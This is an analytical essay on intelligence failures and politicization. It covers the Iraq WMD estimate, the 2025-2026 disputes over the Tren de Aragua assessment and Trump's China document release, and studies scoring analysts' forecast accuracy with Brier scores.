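On chemical weapons, the agencies built one uncertain judgment on top of another. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this "layering" and described the steps:

1. Analysts thought that a particular kind of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Because they saw such trucks, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
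3. Largely because of those movements, they judged that Iraq was producing chemical weapons again and might have 500 tons of agent, much of it new.

According to Kerr, the trucks could have been there to decontaminate the site, but they could also have been there in case of fire.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step had a 70% chance of being right, given the one before. The chance that the whole chain was right would be:

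0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

This shows how little the trucks proved about new production, but it is not the probability that Iraq had chemical weapons, since some might have been left over from before 1991. The senators objected that the agencies had dropped the uncertainty along the way, not that they had reasoned in steps, which analysts often have to do. The agencies did admit in the estimate, however, that they had "little specific information" on the size of the stockpile.

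### Does groupthink fit?

Irving Janis, the psychologist who popularized the term groupthink in 1972, used it in a fairly specific sense. He studied small groups of advisers, such as the one around President Kennedy that approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argued that people in a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. Janis thought this was more likely when the group was cut off from outsiders and its leader had made his preference clear.

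The senators used a looser definition, in which members of a group adjust their opinions to what they believe the consensus to be. They found four signs of it:

- analysts considered few alternatives
- they gathered information selectively
- they felt pressure to conform or to withhold criticism
- they explained away contrary evidence together

The evidence for some of this is good. Collectors were told to find out where Iraq's banned weapons were and how many it was making, but not whether it had any. Analysts tended to assume that sources who denied the programmes existed were lying or ignorant, and to value those who confirmed them. The agencies could have appointed a devil's advocate or a "red team" to attack the prevailing view, but did not.

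Still, Janis's theory of close-knit groups is a poor fit for analysts spread across more than a dozen rival agencies. The Department of Energy argued with the CIA over the tubes for well over a year, and a former senior official compared one round of tests to "throwing a lighted match into gasoline". When the CIA questioned Curveball's reliability in February 2003, a DIA officer complained in an email that the CIA was "up to their old tricks". The estimate also contained open dissents, which Janis would not have expected from a group intent on agreeing.

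Pressure to conform is the only one of the four signs of groupthink that requires a group. An analyst with a firm belief can consider few alternatives, gather information selectively and explain away contrary evidence while working alone. The best evidence of pressure to conform concerns the Department of Energy, which rejected the strongest evidence for a nuclear programme but still agreed that Iraq had restarted one. Its analyst denied any political pressure but admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. This evidence covers only one agency's judgement on one question, and the department may have feared looking foolish more than it wanted to please the other agencies.

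Groupthink might better describe a smaller group, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis. It had a leading role on both the tubes and Curveball, and its analysts defended their views stubbornly. But they seem to have sincerely believed what they wrote. Showing groupthink there would require evidence that analysts kept private doubts to themselves in meetings.

People outside the agencies accused of groupthink mostly shared their belief, as the NIC's vice chairman expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was an important exception. Its experts had seen Iraq's rocket tubes and sided with the Department of Energy. About two weeks before the war, the IAEA's head told the Security Council that his inspectors had "found no evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The IAEA's advantage seems to have been better access to the facts more than freedom from pressure.

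The senators' other phrase, "collective presumption", is more accurate than "group think" because it means that many people assumed the same thing, without implying that they did so in order to agree.

### The surprise of 1991

Much of that presumption arose because the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War. In 1990 analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. They learned only after the war that Iraq had been secretly pursuing many ways of enriching uranium.

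They had underestimated the biological programme even more. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted making 30,165 litres, about thirty times as much.

In 1990, analysts treated a lack of evidence as a sign that there was little to find in Iraq. They later concluded that a lack of evidence meant little in Iraq's case. There was a good deal of truth in that, but they took it too far, and by 2002 they were treating a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. In a memo to a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the mobile laboratories were "well hidden".

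In the introduction to the 2002 estimate, the analysts recalled that limited information had led them to underestimate Saddam before. The NIC later observed that they had worried about another surprise like the one in 1991. The senators thought that criticism of the agencies after September 11 for failing to "connect the dots" had probably added to this worry. Their view is plausible but hard to prove.

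This is one of the better-documented examples of Betts's warning that the remedy for one kind of error can produce another. The agencies' information also got worse just as they became more confident. They had depended heavily on UN inspectors, who left in 1998, and after that they had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on the weapons programmes.

### Jervis's reply

In a 2006 article and his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis argued that the official inquiries had assumed that such a bad result must have come from bad reasoning. He thought the agencies' central inference was sensible. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors, and endured years of ruinous sanctions that he could apparently have ended by proving he had disarmed. The obvious explanation was that he still had something to hide. The truth, that he had got rid of the weapons but would not cooperate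 fully or convincingly show they were gone, seemed much less likely.

Jervis agreed that the analysts had made serious mistakes. They were far too certain, and they did not notice how much their reading of each new report depended on what they already believed. Better analysts would therefore have written a less certain estimate, but they would not have told the president that Iraq had disarmed.

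The two inquiries came closer to this view than their harsh language suggests. The senators accepted that analysts could reasonably have concluded Iraq "may have retained" some of its old weapons. The commission also found the original suspicion reasonable, but thought the agencies "should have been less wrong".

On chemical and biological weapons, Jervis is probably right. Suppose Saddam's record alone justified an 80% probability that he had kept some weapons. An analyst who set aside the evidence from Curveball and the tanker trucks would still have put the probability at about 80%. That would have justified writing that Iraq "probably" had these weapons, but not the estimate's unqualified "has."

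His argument is weaker on nuclear weapons. Without the tubes, the agencies would have had little reason to abandon their judgment of December 2000 that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear programme. That judgment was correct, and it was close to the opposite of what they wrote in 2002. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) similarly found that before 2002 the agencies had a generally accurate picture of the nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated the chemical and biological weapons. It suggested that political pressure was behind the change, but the Senate committee and the commission found no evidence that pressure had altered the judgments.

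Jervis's conclusion also depends on how much analysts should have learned from searches that found nothing. With starting odds of 4 to 1 again, five independent failed searches would lower the odds only to about 2.4 to 1, or 70%, if Iraq was so good at hiding weapons that each search would miss them 90% of the time. If each search would miss them half the time, the odds would fall to 1 to 8, or 11%. How much the failures should have changed analysts' minds therefore depends on how well they thought Iraq could hide weapons, and after 1991 they had reason to think it could do so very well.

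The agencies had less excuse after November 2002, when inspectors returned to Iraq and could visit the sites the agencies had named. At the Amiriyah vaccine institute, which the estimate had listed as a biological weapons site, the inspectors found no evidence of weapons work. Many analysts dismissed such findings because they thought the inspectors were inexperienced and the Iraqis were good at deceiving them. The agencies could have defended much of their suspicion in October 2002, but by March 2003 they should have been considerably less sure of it.

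## Political pressure on intelligence estimates

The Senate committee and the presidential commission both found no evidence that political pressure had altered the agencies' judgments on Iraq. Paul Pillar, who coordinated those judgments, thought the inquiries had looked for the wrong kind of pressure. The question has become more urgent since 2025, because the Trump administration and its critics now accuse each other of politicizing intelligence. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Betts (2025) worried that whichever party is out of power will stop believing the agencies are neutral.

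### Four forms of politicization

In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Julia Curlee distinguishes four forms of politicization. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, worked on the National Security Council staff under Joe Biden and at the start of Trump's second term, and she severely criticizes what she saw there.

Direct manipulation means demanding a different conclusion, or appointing people who will supply it. Curlee's main example is from 1967, when General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, reduced estimates of enemy strength to show progress. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, objected. A few months later the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, and Curlee thinks the scale of the attack exposed the suppressed numbers. Rovner found that President Johnson's administration at first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and only later politicized it. Curlee also admits to taking part in a small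 case herself. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general used her laptop to delete the part of a graph that showed attacks rising, then told her to print the graph for his call with the president, which she did.

In indirect politicization, leaders don't order a conclusion but make the answer they want clear through the questions they ask, how often they ask them, and whom they invite to meetings. Curlee's example is the pressure under Presidents Nixon and Ford to take a darker view of Soviet nuclear forces. The best-known episode came in 1976, when the CIA let a panel of outside hardliners, known as Team B, write a rival assessment. Rovner counts this as politicization, but it is hard to classify because asking outsiders to attack a settled view is also a standard remedy for shared assumptions. The agencies' failure to do so was one of the complaints about the Iraq estimate. Team B was a form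 of pressure if officials picked its members for their known opinions and the agencies then hardened their estimates to placate them, but the exercise worked as it should if the agencies changed their minds because Team B had better arguments.

Officials who cherry-pick leave the estimate unchanged and use only the reports that suit them. Curlee cites the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans, which passed raw intelligence on Iraq to senior officials outside the normal channels in 2002 and 2003. She also cites the public use of Curveball's stories about mobile laboratories, but this is a weaker example of cherry-picking because the agencies believed him too.

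Officials can retaliate against analysts for what they have already written. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, publicly revoked the security clearances of 37 people, including a leading expert on Russia. Intelligence officers cannot work without a clearance, and many need one for jobs after they leave the government.

Direct manipulation changes an estimate's conclusion, so comparing drafts may reveal it. Indirect pressure is more likely to change the emphasis or remove a caveat. Cherry-picking misleads the public about what the agencies think. Retaliation can affect only estimates that analysts have yet to write.

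### Did pressure shape the Iraq estimate?

The presidential commission looked for more than crude threats and found no politicization "even under the broader definition used by the CIA's Ombudsman". The commission's words are quoted on War and Decision, the website of a book by the former Pentagon official Douglas Feith, who has an obvious interest in the matter.

Pillar did not dispute what the analysts had told the investigators. In a 2006 discussion, Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said that both inquiries had basically asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that the answer, "not surprisingly", was no. In his article of that year, quoted in the press report *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq*, he called direct attempts to change a judgment "rare" and "almost always unsuccessful". He thought the pressure had worked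 in three other ways:

- Officials kept asking for material that would support a war, so analysts spent their time on that and not on other threats.
- Dozens of analysts, writing about everything from aluminium tubes to drones, each made small choices of wording in a climate where everyone knew which answer was welcome.
- Drafts that suited the policy got through review more easily than drafts that did not.

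The commission noticed that managers reviewed papers unevenly but did not ask them why. Pillar thought the managers wanted to avoid sending policymakers unwelcome papers.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* argued that if intelligence had been politicized, the agencies had done it themselves. This is a reasonable point about who deserves the blame, but it matters less to a reader of the estimate, which would be biased the same way whether an official or a nervous manager had slanted it.

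Rovner's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) relies mainly on evidence about timing. It argues that analysts in the United States and Britain were candid about how little they knew until mid-2002, when leaders began to press for support and the assessments became firmer. The American estimate that October put Iraq's stockpile of chemical agent at 100 to 500 tons, although no earlier estimate had gone above 100. The analysts had no new information to support the higher figure, which they took from the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war. Three days after the estimate, the CIA published a white paper that omitted phrases such as "we judge" and played down the disagreements among the agencies.

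British officials were franker about why they wanted the agencies' name on a document. While the prime minister's staff were preparing a public dossier on Iraq, one of them suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's agreed assessments. He thought this would make it "more interesting to the media".

The timing fits Rovner's theory, but the mistakes about the aluminium tubes and Curveball began well before the summer of 2002. The criticism after September 11 had given the agencies another reason to sound more alarmed.

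Pillar conceded that without politicization there would probably have been no "fundamental differences in the judgments" about weapons, but he expected differences in wording, caveats and emphasis. These differences matter because the main criticism from Jervis and both inquiries was that the agencies had been too certain.

A former analyst in the CIA's Counterterrorism Center recalled in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Politicization of the Intelligence Community is Extremely Dangerous* (2017) that she and her colleagues saw no substantial ties between Saddam Hussein and al Qaeda. Officials asked them to look for evidence of such ties anyway. According to Pillar, the agencies never judged the relationship to be anything close to an alliance. So analysts resisted pressure on al Qaeda, where they thought the officials were wrong, but dropped their caveats about Iraq's weapons, where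 they already agreed with the officials. This suggests that pressure mostly makes analysts surer of what they already believe. The comparison is weak, though, because it covers only two questions from one war and the evidence on them differed.

Pressure may have done more harm after October 2002. Rovner argued that once the agencies had published their conclusions, they could not revise them without publicly admitting a mistake. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq and found nothing, neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered. Rovner describes how Tyler Drumheller, a CIA division chief, spent months pursuing Iraq's foreign minister, a source recruited by French intelligence. The minister had reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile laboratories. CIA headquarters refused to meet one of Drumheller's subordinates, and someone told him that the issue was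 no longer intelligence but "regime change". If the story is accurate, it is better evidence of political pressure than the timing of the estimate. But other officials may have ignored the minister simply because they were sure he was wrong.

In 2008 the Senate committee published another report, on officials' public statements. Its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had made "significant claims that were not supported by the intelligence". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, he added that some of that intelligence was contradicted or did not exist. This is compatible with the 2004 finding, because a government can misrepresent an estimate without changing it. Pillar thought the Bush administration had done this over al Qaeda, which he called "a manufactured issue". Officials had less need to misrepresent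 the estimate on weapons, because it already supported much of their case.

### The Tren de Aragua assessment

A dispute in 2025 left a much clearer record of what officials asked analysts to change. Days after Trump returned to office that January, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council (NIC) whether Venezuela's government was directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, in the United States. Curlee, who relayed the request, says it came from Stephen Miller, Trump's homeland security adviser, and matched the conditions in the Alien Enemies Act almost word for word. That 1798 law lets a president deport citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. The question was politically loaded, but unlike the Senate's 2002 question about "Iraq's programs", it did not presuppose its answer.

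The NIC answered on February 26 that the government did not control the gang. On March 15 Trump invoked the law anyway, declaring that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime". The New York Times revealed the contradiction five days later.

On March 24 Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, emailed Michael Collins, the NIC's acting chair, and told him to "rethink" the assessment. He wanted a new version that reflected "basic common sense" by the end of the week. On April 3 Kent asked for more rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump. Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported the wording of the emails in the Times.

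Asking analysts to reconsider an assessment is normal, but it becomes improper when it comes with pressure for a particular answer. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* suggests an innocent explanation for Kent's request, that he wanted analysts to consider recent interviews with detained migrants. Kent's defenders say he only wanted a fuller account of what the agencies knew, but Barnes, Haberman and Savage reported in *Trump appointee pressed analyst to redo intelligence on Venezuelan gang* that the agencies had collected little new information since February. Kent also said he wanted to protect Gabbard and the president, which is hard to explain as a concern about evidence.

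The NIC's second version, finished on April 7, again concluded that the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The analysts wrote that the government treated the gang as a threat and had cleared it out of its prison base in 2023, and that they had not detected the communications and payments that control would require. The released text, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), also describes loosely organized cells, some of which only use the gang's name.

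FBI analysts agreed with the main judgment but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them as proxies. The analysts relied on interviews with people under arrest, whom most other agencies did not believe.

Collins accepted some of Kent's edits, and the new version explained the FBI's dissent at greater length. Kent was pleased with it and pushed to have it declassified, apparently because he thought the FBI's view helped the president. The pressure changed some of the text but not the conclusion, as Pillar would have expected.

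In May, a week after the memo became public, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. Her office told the Associated Press that the two opposed Trump, but gave no examples. One of her aides wrote that they had "politicized intelligence", according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims*. An official told the Times that Collins's removal had nothing to do with the assessment. Others asked why he had lost his job if Kent was happy with his work.

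Nobody has proved that the assessment was the reason for the firings. But the effect on later estimates depends on what other analysts believe, and many would probably believe it was. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, analysts could "only conclude" that their jobs depended on pleasing the president.

### Iran and China

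In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produced an assessment, marked preliminary and low confidence, that the attack had done less damage than Trump claimed. Betts recounts that the administration repudiated the assessment after the press reported it. Curlee attributes the administration's firing of the DIA's director to such assessments. Trump's officials were entitled to doubt a preliminary judgment that the DIA itself held with low confidence. But if they fired the director for it, other agencies have a reason to withhold their own preliminary judgments, even when a president needs them quickly.

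On July 16, 2026, Trump gave a televised address accusing China of interfering in the 2020 election and released a large collection of intelligence documents. In an assessment published in 2021, the agencies had found no sign that a foreign power tried to alter registrations, ballots or results in that election. They did find that China had been collecting information on American voters and politics since at least 2008, according to *'Shocking vulnerabilities'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the new files added detail about that collection but did not change the agencies' conclusion.

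Trump said in a speech that China had illicitly acquired 220 million voter files. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the data was not confidential and that political consultants routinely buy such files. Some White House officials had worried before the speech that releasing the material could mislead people.

Analysts had never assessed much of the released material. One FBI report contained a single source's claim that China had sent tens of thousands of fake driving licences to the United States so that its sympathizers could vote for Biden. Curlee objects most strongly to a three-page CIA note alleging that the Chinese Communist Party decided in 2018 to defeat Trump. The note had no date, serial number, named office or description of its sources, so a reader could not tell who had written it or how much to trust it. A CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all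 of these.

The release was cherry-picking in Curlee's sense, since it did not change the 2021 assessment. Trump also alleged that officials had kept the intelligence from him, and ordered an investigation. TheWrap's *Trump Accuses China of 'Sinister Election Meddling' in Biden's 2020 Win* reported that he wanted those responsible fired and, "if appropriate", criminally charged.

### The administration's account

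Trump's officials say they are ending the politicization of intelligence, and they have some evidence that it existed. Gillmore (2026), in *Newly Declassified Documents Describe China’s Election Influence Efforts*, quotes an email from the July release in which an unnamed intelligence officer complained that the agencies were avoiding any mention of elections when they wrote about China, "for non-substantive reasons". One officer's complaint does not prove this, but an investigator would want to follow it up.

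The administration's best evidence concerns an assessment of Russian interference that the agencies finished in December 2016, after Trump had won his first election. They judged that Vladimir Putin had wanted to undermine faith in American democracy, to damage Hillary Clinton, and to help Trump win. In 2025 John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director and a Trump appointee, asked the agency's own analysts to review how this assessment came about. Their report, CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), contains serious criticisms:

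- The main authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to agree it with other agencies. The reviewers saw no clear operational need for the hurry.
- The heads of the agencies were unusually involved. One working day before the only coordination meeting, John Brennan, then the CIA's director, told his staff that he and two other agency heads had reached a "strong consensus" on what Russia had intended.
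- The DIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau had no part in it, and the NIC saw the final draft only hours before publication.
- The claim that Putin "aspired" to help Trump rested mainly on one secret report, yet the CIA and the FBI gave it high confidence. The National Security Agency gave it moderate confidence, which the reviewers thought was right.
- The authors left out credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.
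- FBI leaders insisted on including the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. Brennan sided with them over the objections of his own Russia experts.

The reviewers still found the assessment "defensible" and much of its analysis better than usual. They criticized only one of the three judgments about Putin's aims. Their findings support a complaint about process, but not Gabbard's public claim that President Obama had ordered a narrative he "knew to be false". Curlee accepts that the review found real problems, and notes that a bipartisan Senate committee had earlier endorsed the assessment. Betts thinks the Trump side's abuses far outweigh any lapses by intelligence officers.

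The analysts who wrote the 2016 assessment consistently told the reviewers that they had not felt pressed to reach a particular conclusion. The Iraq analysts had told their investigators much the same. Anyone who agrees with Pillar that such denials prove little about Iraq should give the 2016 denials no more weight. Likewise, Trump's supporters cannot treat Brennan's message to his staff as improper pressure while treating Kent's emails as routine.

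### How anyone could tell whether analysts are holding back

Curlee believes that analysts have learned to keep quiet. Her main example is the war with Iran, where she writes that the White House seemed surprised that Tehran was willing to close the Strait of Hormuz and that the regime survived the death of its supreme leader. She blames this on analysis that was "shut out, punished, or ignored". But leaders can ignore an excellent estimate, so their surprise does not show that analysts held anything back. Analysts may also have made a wrong forecast and reported it honestly. Choosing between these explanations would require seeing what the agencies wrote before the war.

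Complaints from analysts are more direct evidence. In 2015 about 50 analysts working for US Central Command formally complained that senior officials had altered their assessments of the Islamic State and al Qaeda's Syrian branch, according to reports cited by War on the Rocks. The intelligence agencies have an ombudsman for such cases. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, by Zulauf, who has held the post, describes the role. The number of complaints is a poor measure of pressure, because the ombudsman works within the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and analysts who fear for their careers may not complain to anyone there. A fall in complaints could therefore mean either that pressure has eased or that more analysts are afraid to report it.

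Documents would be more reliable evidence of political pressure. An investigator could compare first drafts with published versions, and what analysts wrote to one another with what they sent to policymakers. According to Rovner, internal papers before the Iraq war included doubts that were missing from the versions for policymakers. The investigator could also check whether drafts with unwelcome conclusions took longer to be approved, or whether managers had stopped commissioning work on awkward subjects. Curlee reports that the CIA has retracted 19 finished papers on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism. Ratcliffe said the papers had failed the agency's standards of objectivity. An outsider could test that explanation by checking whether the CIA left in place papers with similar flaws but more welcome conclusions.

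Even a suspicion of self-censorship makes an estimate less useful, because a reader can no longer take much comfort from the absence of a warning. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real. Suppose also that analysts who speak freely would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real, and never if it were not. If they give no warning, the probability that the danger is real falls to:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

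If fear stops half of the warnings, analysts would warn of a real danger only 40% of the time. The probability after silence is then:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

The estimate would read the same in both cases, but the danger would be more than twice as likely in the second. A president who received a reassuring estimate on AGI would have the same difficulty judging the danger if the analysts thought they could lose their jobs for writing an alarming one.

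## How accurate agencies are beyond the famous failures

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, but not when analysts correctly judge that two hostile countries will not go to war. Scholars study September 11, the Soviet collapse and Iraq because something went wrong or seemed to. Cases chosen this way cannot give an error rate, however many there are.

Suppose one agency makes 20 important judgments in a decade and another makes 1,000, and each gets five wrong, leading to five inquiries. The first agency has an error rate of 25% and the second 0.5%, but someone who read only the inquiries could not tell which agency was more accurate.

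Missed attacks also attract more study than false alarms, because an attack is hard to overlook and people soon forget one that was feared but never came. The false alarm over Iraq was an exception because it helped to start a war. Successes are even harder to count. If a warning leads the police to break up a plot, nobody can prove that the plot would have worked, and the agency may keep the case secret to protect an informant.

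Researchers can avoid this problem by checking every forecast an agency makes over several years, including the dull ones, but few have had the chance.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

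Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a president will be re-elected and a 30% chance that a ceasefire will collapse by June. The president wins and the ceasefire holds. The two scores are:

- election: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- ceasefire: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average score is 0.065. A perfect forecaster would score 0, someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, and someone who was always certain and wrong would score 1, the worst possible. Analysts get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so this scoring method gives them no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

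The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Forecasts need both to be useful. If 40% of the events on a list occur, someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely.

### The Canadian forecasts

The best evidence on ordinary intelligence work comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials across the Canadian government. In internal versions of their reports, they gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, they judged it "very unlikely",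 or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months.

Two experts from outside the division worked out what had happened in each case. They both checked the same 50 forecasts as a test and agreed on 90% of them.

Of the 1,514 forecasts in the final set, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

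The forecasts were also well calibrated. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes cut the gap to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by turning 75% into 90%. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

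People usually become overconfident on hard questions, but these analysts became more underconfident. They were also more cautious when the subject mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers.

The American agencies' main error on Iraq was overconfidence, but one famous case is poor evidence of how analysts usually err. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock complain that analysts' training warns against overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. They worry that such warnings will mainly make estimates vaguer.

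The study left out about 16% of the forecasts because they used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into numbers. It also left out a fifth of the forecasts that did have numbers, because they had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes put the vaguely worded forecasts back in and counted them as 50%, the average score rose only to 0.097.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018) found similar results in a larger set of forecasts, this time by translating verbal probabilities into numbers. Key judgments were as accurate as other forecasts, which counts against the idea that easy questions had inflated the scores. But only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts could be coded, and the other 44% may well have included many of the hardest subjects.

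Nobody can say whether other countries' agencies do as well. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track their own accuracy.

### Did amateurs beat analysts with secret information?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Teams from universities and industry competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions about world politics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by recruiting thousands of volunteers and combining their forecasts.

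In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years of the tournament. The same people tended to do well throughout, so luck cannot explain their success. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. Forecasters also did better if they had some training in probability or worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

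Press reports later claimed that the project's best volunteers, known as superforecasters, were 30% more accurate than intelligence officers with access to classified information. A review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, calls this a misconception. The figure comes from a study led by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, who compared the project with a prediction market on a classified network. Analysts used points to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price of a share served as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

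The Good Judgment Project's error was about a third lower than that of the agencies' prediction market. But Goldstein used the project's best method of combining forecasts from its volunteers in general, not only from superforecasters. That method tends to beat prediction markets anyway, so part of the gap comes from how the forecasts were combined rather than from better forecasters. The comparison also didn't cover the reports that agencies send to policymakers.

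Even so, people without security clearances did surprisingly well. Either secret information added little on these questions, or the analysts' market didn't reflect it well.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the same kind of market with intelligence reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that the agencies considered high quality and turned each into a question for the market. The reports gave probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the number each forecast seemed to imply. On average, the market missed the outcome by 30 percentage points and the reports by 42.

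The reports were also poorly calibrated. Of the 24 events that they seemed to rate at around 70%, only eight happened. The typical gap between probability and frequency was about 31 percentage points, compared with 13 for the Canadian forecasts. The wording of the questions may explain part of this. In an example the researchers invented to show their method, a report's warning of possible "widespread fighting" becomes a question about whether clashes will kill at least 100 people in one week before a set date. The narrower event is less likely, so readers who relied on the general warning would overestimate its probability.

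Mandel (2019) argued in *Too soon to tell* that the study had mostly tested the five analysts who read the reports. Before opening each report, each analyst had written down their own probabilities alone. These had an average Brier score of 0.194, about as good as the market's 0.188. The probabilities they attributed to the reports scored worse, at 0.252, so their accuracy fell only when they had to guess what somebody else had meant. Mandel thinks the study leaves open whether the market was more accurate than the reports.

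His objection is strong, but it also matters that the reports were hard to interpret. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more. Kent's colleagues had disagreed about as badly in 1951 over what "serious possibility" meant.

### Why good scores reveal little about novel threats

The questions in these studies mostly concern familiar kinds of events. Countries hold elections and break ceasefires every year, so analysts can look up how often these happen. Most of the Canadian forecasts covered periods of about a year or less, and researchers could score a forecast only if they could tell clearly afterwards whether the event had happened. A new kind of danger has no past cases to count, and may be decades away or hard to define before anyone has seen it.

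An agency could also miss the most important events in its region for decades and still publish an excellent average score. The Canadian analysts were covering the Middle East in 2011, when popular uprisings brought down the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 1,514 forecasts gave a ruler a 10% chance of falling. Each would score 0.01 if he survived and 0.81 if he fell. If the ruler fell in all ten cases, the average for the whole set would rise by only about 0.005, say from 0.074 to 0.079.

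With rare disasters the Brier score barely separates a good forecaster from a careless one. Take a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a century in which it happens once:

| Analyst's forecast every year | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 0.0115 |

The analyst who put the danger at 0% scores almost as well as the one who judged it correctly, and better than the one who overstated it. But if a miss would do several hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, the government needed a warning every year, and the first analyst would never have given one.

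The scores make it harder to believe that intelligence analysts are simply bad at judgment, at least in Canada. If agencies do much worse on novel threats, that may be because they have less evidence, as Betts would expect. Zegart could reply that an organization well suited to familiar questions can still be badly suited to new ones.

Past estimates of new weapons are closer to the problem of assessing unprecedented threats, because the weapons were new to the country building them and analysts had to judge how far a secret programme had progressed.

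### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, the CIA's predecessor made the first US intelligence estimate of when the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb. It gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and warned that projections of this kind were "at best educated guesswork". According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the analysts' later estimates were more precise but less accurate, because they moved towards 1953.

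In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The estimate said it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1950, but gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A joint committee of the agencies kept to those dates in July 1949, and the CIA repeated them on August 24, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

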